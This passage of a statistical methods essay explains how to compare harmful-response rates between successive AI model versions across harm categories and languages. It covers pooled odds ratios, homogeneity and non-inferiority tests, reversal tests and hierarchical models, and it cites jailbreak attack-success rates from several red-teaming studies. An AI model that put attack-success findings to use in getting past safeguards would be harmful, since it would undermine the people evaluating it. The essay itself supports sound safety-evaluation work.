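| Claude, image | 7.0% | 19% | 3.1 | 10.9% | 1.6 |
| Claude, text | 14.3% | 20% | 1.5 | 11.6% | 0.79 |
| Pixtral, image | 61.2% | 50% | 0.63 | 45.5% | 0.53 |
| Pixtral, text | 63.6% | 60% | 0.86 | 55.4% | 0.71 |
| Qwen, image | 45.4% | 35.4% | 0.66 | 31.9% | 0.56 |
| Qwen, text | 31.9% | 33.5% | 1.08 | 30.5% | 0.94 |

With either set of annotators, GPT got worse on prompts with images and better on text-only prompts, and its odds ratio for images is about five times its odds ratio for text. Stricter annotators would have raised both rates, so strictness alone can't explain why one rose and the other fell. Claude's odds ratio for images is about twice its odds ratio for text. The Pixtral and Qwen families improved more on prompts with images than on text-only prompts.

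An approximate Breslow–Day test supports the difference for GPT. With each prompt counted as a single response (363 of each type per model), the statistic is about 31 with nine annotators and 35 with twelve, on one degree of freedom. Either value would be extremely unlikely if the two prompt types shared an odds ratio. The calculation is rough because several people rated each response and both models answered the same prompts. It also relies on the old rates from Ford and colleagues, which match the rating counts in *Alignment Drift*. That paper's main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o (6.7% with images and 4.3% without), but these don't match its own counts.

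Images and text are types of prompt, not harm categories. *Alignment Drift* does not report how results changed between releases within each harm category, and its regression for attack success gives category the same effect in every model. The regression therefore assumes that the effect of switching models is the same across harm categories, and can't test whether it is.

The answer also depends on where an evaluator sets the threshold for "harmful". Generic refusals made up 62.8% of the ratings for GPT-4o, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Ratings of "mildly harmful" rose from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 13.9% for GPT-5, while more serious ratings became less common.

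| Ratings that count as harmful | GPT-4o | GPT-5, 12 annotators | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 19.2% | 26.6% | 1.52 |
| Moderate or worse | 15.2% | 12.7% | 0.81 |
| Extreme only | 5.2% | 1.4% | 0.27 |

These odds ratios were also calculated from the published counts. The pattern fits OpenAI's move towards partial answers, although the study can't establish the cause. The pattern is another reason to expect uneven results across categories. If failures are mostly mild in one category and mostly serious in another, the same shift towards milder failures could raise the first category's odds ratio above 1 and lower the second's below 1.

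### Comparisons across languages

Ford and colleagues included harm category in their regression, but they let its effect vary by language, not by model. Their results can therefore indicate whether some categories are easier to attack, but not whether models differ more in one category than in another. They found no clear difference in attack success between categories. The odds of a successful attack were 0.74 times as high for illegal activity as for disinformation (95% credible interval 0.44 to 1.16), and 0.81 times as high for unethical behaviour as for disinformation (0.49 to 1.36). Only 68 scenarios concerned disinformation, and prompts varied greatly in how often they succeeded, so the analysis could easily have missed moderate differences.

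The difference between the models changed with language. In English, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against Pixtral Large and 31.2% against Qwen Omni, an odds ratio of about 2.2. In Spanish, the rates were 32.0% and 35.6%, an odds ratio of 0.85. The paper's own estimates, which compare the models' responses to the same prompt, are 3.7 for English and 0.78 for Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, but if the Spanish raters were more lenient, that should have lowered both models' rates without reversing their order.

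Pixtral is not the riskier model for Spanish-speaking users, although combining the two languages would give a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio of about 1.4, which suggests that it is. This comparison is between different developers' models rather than successive versions of one model, but it still gives an evaluator who updates a multilingual model good reason to check each language separately.

### One general safety tendency or many

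If a model's responses to harmful requests depended on a single general tendency to refuse, an update that strengthened that tendency should reduce harmful output in every category. Zhang and colleagues found considerable evidence for such a tendency. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and collected ten responses per prompt and language from each model configuration. Many configurations were the same model at different levels of randomness.

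Configurations that were safer in one category were usually safer in the others. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that explain many correlated results, the first factor was 7.37 times as strong as the second. The researchers took a ratio above 3 as evidence that one factor dominates. On XSafety, another multilingual test, the ratio was only 3.31. After the researchers fitted a model with a single safety score for each configuration, results for prompts in the same category were barely more correlated than results for prompts in different categories.

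A shared tendency can still produce different odds ratios. In the simplest model that Zhang and colleagues considered, the log odds of a safe response depend on the configuration's safety score θ and the prompt's difficulty β:

ln(odds of a safe response) = θ − β

If an update raises θ by 1, the log odds rise by 1 on every prompt, so all prompts share one odds ratio. The researchers chose a second model because it fitted the data better:

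ln(odds of a safe response) = α(θ − β)

Here α measures how strongly a prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. The same update now multiplies the odds of a safe response by 1.6 on a prompt with α = 0.5 and by 7.4 on a prompt with α = 2. Every prompt improves and a single score still explains the results, but the odds ratios differ widely. Categories could still have similar odds ratios if their mixes of prompts were similar.

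The category rankings provide more direct evidence against a common effect. A common odds ratio shifts the log odds by the same amount in every category, so the categories would rank in the same order for two models that differed only in this way, apart from chance. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between the configurations' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and found a value of 0.465. Requests for personal information were almost always the safest category, but the middle half of the rankings spanned ten places for each of fraud, animal abuse and bullying.

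In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar variety in the harmful content that 23 models produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for help with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright violations, while GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising content. These scores measure how harmful the content was, not how often a model produced it, so they can't be turned into odds ratios.

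The rankings in Zhang and colleagues' study are also limited evidence about updates. Many categories had similar average rates, so small differences could change their order. Most pairs of configurations came from different developers or different models, and successive versions of one model may well agree more closely.

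## Deciding whether to report the pooled odds ratio, and what to report instead

In the example where the weapons failure rate tripled, an evaluator could truthfully write that the odds of a harmful response fell by 41% on average. A reader would take that to mean that the new version is safer, which is wrong for weapons prompts. Before testing either version, the evaluator should therefore write down a rule for what goes in the first line of the report.

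### The steps in order

The first step is to write down the claim that the number has to support.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The new version gave fewer harmful responses on this test set | The difference between the total rates |
| Users will see fewer harmful responses | A difference weighted by real traffic |
| No category got worse | An upper limit on the change in every category |
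| The odds of failure fell by the same proportion everywhere | The pooled odds ratio, with evidence that the category odds ratios are close |

Only the last claim needs the pooled odds ratio. An international guideline that Schnuerch and colleagues cite, ICH E9(R1), likewise requires clinical trial researchers to fix a summary measure that matches the clinical question before they choose a method of estimation.

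Next, the evaluator looks at every category's estimate and interval before running a homogeneity test. The right test is Breslow–Day if the models received separate prompts, a paired test if they received the same prompts, and an exact test if failures are rare. After judging the size and direction of the differences, the evaluator chooses the headline result.

| What the categories show | Headline |
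|---|---|
| A credible reversal in a serious category | The reversal, with any average below it |
| A significant test, but every category improved | An average with the range of category results |
| A non-significant test and wide intervals | An average, with no claim that the change was uniform |
| A non-significant test and narrow intervals | The pooled odds ratio |

A reversal in a less serious category need not displace the average, but the same sentence should name the category.

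**A reversal in a serious category.** The evaluator decides in advance which categories are serious and what makes a reversal credible. A workable definition of "credible" is that people have read the flagged responses and agree with the labels, and that the one-sided p-value for that category alone is below 0.2. This threshold is deliberately lenient. In the version of the example with 100 prompts per category, weapons failures rose from 2 to 6 and the Breslow–Day p-value was 0.14, so a rule based on that test would have allowed the pooled figure as the headline result. Responses got worse on five weapons prompts and better on one, which gives a one-sided exact p-value of 0.11, so under this definition the evaluator would not headline the pooled figure.

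The low bar will cause false alarms in up to one in five evaluations for each serious category that did not change. But a false alarm only means running both versions again on some new weapons prompts, which is a small burden compared with releasing a model whose weapons failures have tripled.

When the Breslow–Day test is significant but every category improved, the pooled odds ratio still gives the right direction, and the range of the category odds ratios shows how much the size of the improvement varies. In the example with four tiers of severity, the pooled odds ratio is 0.66 and the tiers range from 0.42 to 0.94. An evaluator should report both, and should add that the most severe tier improved least. Chance spreads the estimates out, so the observed range tends to be wider than the true one, and the estimate at each end needs its own confidence interval.

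A non-significant Breslow–Day test with wide confidence intervals does not show that the odds ratios are uniform. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* similarly warns that a lack of significance in a subset of patients does not establish that the treatments are equivalent there, and recommends confidence intervals instead. To claim uniformity, an evaluator has to show that the odds ratios are close, which takes a lot of data. In the original example, weapons failures fell from 20 to 10 in 400 prompts. Showing that the weapons odds ratio is within 25% of 0.5 would take about 4,800 weapons prompts per version, even if the observed ratio were exactly 0.5.

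### Why the rule comes before the results

The usual rule in medical statistics is to test for homogeneity and pool only if the test is not significant. Kabaila and Tissera quote a textbook that says it "makes no sense" to pool odds ratios that differ significantly. *Advanced stratification analyses in molecular association meta-analysis* (Lin, Ma and Huang, 2020) tells researchers who study genes and disease not to combine strata when the test's p-value is 0.10 or less.

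The advice about significant results is sensible, but giving every stratum the pooled interval when the test is not significant causes problems. *To test or not to test*, which concerns preliminary tests of normality, explains that analysts usually want such a test to accept its null hypothesis, and so treat weak evidence against an assumption as evidence for it. The analyst also uses the same data twice, first to choose the interval and then to compute it. If the model really got worse on weapons prompts, the homogeneity test is most likely to miss it when chance has made the weapons results look like the others. The pooled interval then doesn't account for the fact that the analyst would have reported something else if the data had come out differently.

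With 100 prompts per category, the Breslow–Day test would miss the difference about half the time, and the rule would then give an odds ratio of about 0.6 for a category where the true value is 3.1. *Statistical Conclusion Validity* describes many studies in which testing a method's assumptions before using it severely distorted the rates of false positives and missed effects.

Medical researchers have abandoned a similar procedure. In a crossover trial, each patient receives two treatments in turn, and for many years the standard analysis used a preliminary test to choose how to compare them. *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (2014) reports that the statistician Peter Freeman calculated how often the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value and concluded that the procedure was "too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

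The decision table above also depends on the results, but it avoids the same objection because it determines only which result the evaluator reports first. The evaluator reports every category's own interval whatever the test shows, and never replaces one with the pooled interval. For all of these intervals to contain their true values at once 95% of the time, each must be slightly wider than usual, as Kabaila and Tissera's were. With four categories, each must be a 98.7% interval.

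Fixing the rule in advance also stops an evaluator from picking the summary that gives the result they want. The average risk ratio in the second example is 0.65 with Mantel–Haenszel weights and 1.17 with weights proportional to category size, so someone who chooses the weights after seeing both results can report either an improvement or a deterioration.

### The case for always reporting an average

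Some statisticians would object that a homogeneity test should not affect whether an average is reported. Many people believe that averaging studies by precision assumes identical effects, but Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re‐evaluation of fixed effect(s) meta‐analysis*, point to other interpretations that do not. In slides on the same subject, Rice and colleagues argue that the average "answers a sensible question regardless of heterogeneity" and that analysts should ask which question a method answers, rather than whether its model is true. On this view, according to *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis*, a homogeneity test simply measures how much the effects vary.

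Stevens replies in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects* that weighting studies by precision makes the quantity being estimated depend on the data. A reviewer who finds different studies is estimating a different average, and learns which average only after finding them.

Both sides have a point, and for an evaluator the answer depends on where the weights come from. Stevens's objection applies fully to the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, whose weights depend on how often each version failed, but not to an average whose weights the evaluator published before the test. The evaluator can always report such an average, but it isn't always a good headline result. Rice and colleagues' argument gives no reason to give an average more prominence than a tripled failure rate in a category the evaluator had already called serious.

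### A risk difference with chosen weights

Let dᵢ be the change in the failure rate in category i, sᵢ its standard error, tᵢ the category's share of traffic and hᵢ the harm that one failure does. With weights uᵢ = tᵢhᵢ, the weighted change and its standard error are

D = Σuᵢdᵢ / Σuᵢ

SE(D) = √(Σuᵢ²sᵢ²) / Σuᵢ

The changes in the second example are −9 points for cybercrime, −4.75 for self-harm, +4 for weapons and −12.25 for fraud. If the four categories have equal traffic and a weapons failure does w times as much harm as any other, the weighted sum of these changes is −26 + 4w. The new version is then better on balance only if w is below 6.5, and many people would put w far higher.

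The break-even value is an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 3.7 to 16 under the discordant counts assumed earlier for shared prompts. At w = 10, the new version is worse by 1.1 points on the weighted scale, with an interval from −0.8 to +3.0, so someone who gives weapons that weight can't yet say whether the update did net harm.

Traffic can matter as much as severity. If weapons requests made up 2% of traffic, cybercrime and self-harm 30% each and fraud 38%, the break-even value would rise from 6.5 to about 110. If the evaluator reports the break-even value, readers can compare it with their own estimate of the harm of a weapons failure, so the evaluator doesn't have to defend a single estimate.

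Test prompts are usually much harder than ordinary requests, so weighting each category's harmful-output rate by its share of traffic is not enough to estimate how often users will see harm. OpenAI warns in its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking that error rates on its difficult prompts are not representative of average production traffic. A weighted average of such rates can still be used to compare model versions.

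*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method that OpenAI has tried. The researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. Where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

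That second figure matters for every calculation in the example, because a category can improve on a hard test set and get worse in use. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, and they underestimated one behaviour's rate by a factor of 21. People without access to private logs can start from public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but still informative predictions.

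### Showing that no category got worse

A developer who wants to claim that an update did no damage in any category can use a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any increase in harmful outputs is tolerably small. The evaluator sets a margin, the largest tolerable increase, and a category passes only if the upper limit of the confidence interval for its increase is below the margin. A set of non-significant tests can't support the claim, because a small test set can easily give non-significant results even when the update did damage.

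For weapons, treating the responses as independent,

s = √(0.02 × 0.98/400 + 0.06 × 0.94/400) = 1.38 points

so the 95% interval for the change is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.38, or about +1.3 to +6.7 points. Accounting for the shared prompts narrows it to +1.6 to +6.4. With a margin of 3 points, cybercrime, self-harm and fraud pass easily because their upper limits are all below zero. Weapons fails, and because its lower limit is above zero, the evaluator can also say that it got worse.

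The claim "no category got worse" means that no category got worse by its margin or more, and it is supported only if every category passes. This requires no correction for multiple tests, because if the claim is false, at least one category did get worse by that much, and that category has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. However, requiring every category to pass lowers the chance of confirming a true claim. If four unchanged categories each have an 80% chance of passing, all four pass only 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require a chance of about 95% for each category.

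Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, used a 3-point margin to check whether faster ways of running a model weaken its refusals. They compared answers to the same prompts using Tango's interval for paired rates, which works better than the simple formula when few prompts are discordant. For the weapons prompts, it gives about +1.8 to +6.7. Rerunning the original model with the prompts in a different order changed its rate by up to 2.75 points, so a much smaller margin would have been hard to test. On 889 new requests, in an analysis they had fixed beforehand, their preferred method raised harmful compliance by 0.6 to 2.6 points on three models. Only two of the models passed, because the upper limit of the interval, not just the measured increase, must be below 3 points.

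One margin rarely suits every category. A 3-point margin would allow the weapons failure rate to rise from 2% to 5%. Yet with 400 independent responses per version, the fraud category would have only about a 15% chance of passing at that margin, even if its failure rate stayed at 30%. A 1-point margin for weapons is more defensible, but an evaluator would need about 3,100 responses per version for an 80% chance of passing if the failure rate hadn't changed. An evaluator who can't collect that many should report the largest increase that the data don't rule out.

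### Testing for a reversal

The Breslow–Day test is sensitive to any difference between odds ratios, including ones that don't matter. In 1985, Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for qualitative interactions, in which a treatment helps some groups and harms others. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) calls it the most widely used test for such interactions.

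The null hypothesis is that no two categories changed in opposite directions. As SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* sets out, the analyst squares each category's dᵢ/sᵢ, then adds up the squares separately for the categories that got worse and those that improved. The test statistic Q is the smaller sum. With k categories,

p = Σ P(χ²ₕ > Q) × B(h), for h = 1 to k − 1

where χ²ₕ has h degrees of freedom and B(h) is the probability of h heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The coin tosses come from the case in which the null hypothesis is hardest to reject. One category has a large real improvement and the others have not changed at all, so each of the others is equally likely to look better or worse.

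In the second example, the sum for the three improved categories is 35.9. The other sum comes from weapons alone and is (4/1.38)² = 8.4. Q is the smaller of the two, 8.4. Weighting the three tail probabilities, 0.0037, 0.0149 and 0.038, by 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 gives a p-value of about 0.012. Using standard errors that account for the shared prompts reduces it to about 0.003.

Hudson and Shojaie explain that, with two categories, the test rejects the null hypothesis when one estimate is positive, the other is negative and both are significant. This is a demanding standard: if the example had the same rates but 100 prompts per category, the p-value would be about 0.25. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes this test and a common alternative as biased and not very powerful. A significant result is strong evidence of a reversal, but an evaluator should never treat a non-significant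 one as grounds for reporting the pooled odds ratio.

Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, split the problem into two questions, whether any category got worse and whether any improved. A reversal requires a yes to both, so the analyst can test each at the full 5% level. The simplest test for the first question is to multiply the smallest one-sided p-value by the number of categories. For weapons this gives 0.0019 × 4, or about 0.007, which is lower than the Gail–Simon result because only one category got worse.

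Zhao and colleagues also found a way to keep categories that clearly improved from adding to the multiple-testing correction. The analyst drops every category whose one-sided p-value for getting worse is above a threshold such as 0.5, divides the remaining p-values by that threshold, and corrects only for the categories that remain. In the example, only weapons remains, so its p-value becomes 0.0019/0.5, or about 0.004. The gain grows with the number of categories. In one of their examples, two of 100 p-values are 0.001 and the rest are close to 1, and the corrected p-value is 0.004 instead of the 0.1 that the ordinary correction gives. The method requires results from different categories to be independent, so prompts that share a scenario across categories would make it invalid.

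*Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applies this approach to data that Gail and Simon had analysed. Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of 0.088, and a version of the newer test gives 0.040. The paper also adds a follow-up procedure that identifies which groups benefited and which were harmed, information a safety team needs.

None of these methods can show that an update lowered the harmful-output rate on fraud prompts and had exactly no effect on weapons prompts, because, as Hudson and Shojaie point out, data can never establish that an effect is exactly zero. To make a similar claim, an evaluator has to choose a margin and test whether the effect on weapons prompts falls within it.

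### When there are many categories

If an update changes nothing and an evaluator tests 20 categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Bonferroni's correction multiplies each p-value by the number of categories, which keeps that chance to at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can detect more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used Holm's method for 21 planned tests. In the four-category example, the exact McNemar p-value for weapons is 0.0015, the third smallest, so Holm's method doubles it to 0.003.

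The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This suits a developer who is looking for categories to investigate and can tolerate a few false alarms.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real increases in harmful output harder to detect. For the most dangerous categories, missing a real increase is worse than raising a false alarm. An evaluator can name two or three of these categories in advance, test each without correction, and apply Holm's method to the rest. The report should state the total number of tests so that readers can judge how seriously to take a single bad result.

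### Hierarchical models and the one bad category

A hierarchical model is a compromise between one odds ratio for all categories and a separate one for each. It treats the true log odds ratios as draws from a common distribution:

ln(odds of failure, old version) = αᵢ

ln(odds of failure, new version) = αᵢ + βᵢ, where βᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here αᵢ is category i's intercept, μ is the average effect, and τ measures how much the effect varies between categories. If a category's own log odds ratio is bᵢ with standard error sᵢ, the model's estimate for it is roughly

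(bᵢ/sᵢ² + μ/τ²) / (1/sᵢ² + 1/τ²)

A category with little data has a large sᵢ, so the model pulls its estimate strongly towards the average. This pull, called shrinkage, reduces the average error over many categories and moderates the extreme estimates that small categories produce by chance.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed software for such models at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *HiBayES*. One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two in coding and two in reasoning. They argue that partial pooling gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, and that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed because a single statistical model estimates everything together.

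Safety evaluators often want to find the one category that differs from the others, and shrinkage can hide it. The next table shows the weapons odds ratio in the second example for different fixed values of τ, treating the responses as independent.

| Spread between categories (τ) | Weapons odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.5 |
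| No shrinkage | 3.1 | 1.4 to 7.0 |

If τ is 0.1, the model's estimate is a significant improvement in the category where failures tripled. A simple estimate of τ from the data is 0.54, which gives a weapons odds ratio of 1.8 with an interval that includes 1. But four categories provide little information about τ, so in a Bayesian model the result depends heavily on the prior, the distribution representing the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data.

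In their two-model example, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between domains a prior that puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. They chose it for comparing accuracy on benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions each, where the data easily outweigh it, and they recommend checking whether a prior makes sense before using it. With that prior on τ, the weapons odds ratio would be about 0.7. An evaluator who copied it into a safety comparison with eight failures by the old model in a category would in effect be assuming that the update worked equally well everywhere. The two-model example also has no term for difficulty that both models share within a domain. Harm categories with failure rates of 2% and 30% need such a term, which is αᵢ above.

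Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is too generous. If the old version failed on 1 of 20 prompts, its interval would run from about 0% to 25%, and nearly any new failure rate below 25% would count as equivalent. Using an equivalence margin avoids this problem.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend similar models with a term for each question in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. NIST notes that these models rest on more assumptions than simple averages but make some of those assumptions checkable. In NIST's analysis, models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. Results varied more between questions in one set, and more between attempts at the same question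 in the other. For harmful output, the first pattern suggests that a few prompts reliably jailbreak the model, and the second suggests a general weakness. A developer would fix these two problems differently.

Hierarchical models are most useful when there are dozens of small categories and nobody has singled any out for special attention. An evaluator who uses one should choose a prior that allows for large differences, report the unshrunken estimates beside the shrunken ones, and keep the serious categories out of the common distribution.

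### A model report of the second example

A report that follows these rules could be as short as this:

*The new version gives harmful responses to weapons prompts three times as often as the old one (6% against 2%). It gives them less often to cybercrime, self-harm and fraud prompts.*

*Both versions answered the same 1,600 prompts once each. One judge labelled all the responses, and people confirmed the 32 weapons responses that it flagged. Before testing, the evaluator named weapons as a serious category and set a margin of 1 point for it and 3 points for the others.*

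| Category (400 prompts) | Old version, harmful | New version, harmful | Only new harmful | Only old harmful | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 8 | 24 | 20 | 4 | +4.0 (+1.6 to +6.4) |
| Cybercrime | 80 | 44 | 14 | 50 | −9.0 (−12.8 to −5.2) |
| Self-harm | 40 | 21 | 9 | 28 | −4.75 (−7.7 to −1.8) |
| Fraud | 120 | 71 | 21 | 70 | −12.25 (−16.8 to −7.7) |

*Weapons failed the non-inferiority test and the other categories passed. The odds ratios differ between categories by more than chance would explain (Cochran's Q = 24.0 on 3 degrees of freedom, p = 0.00003).*

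*Over the whole test set, the harmful-output rate fell by 5.5 points (3.7 to 7.3). If the four categories had equal traffic, the new version would be better on balance only if a weapons failure did less than 6.5 times as much harm as any other (95% interval 3.7 to 16). The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 0.59 (0.50 to 0.70), which does not describe the change on weapons prompts.*

*The prompts are harder than ordinary requests, so these rates do not estimate how often users will receive harmful responses.*
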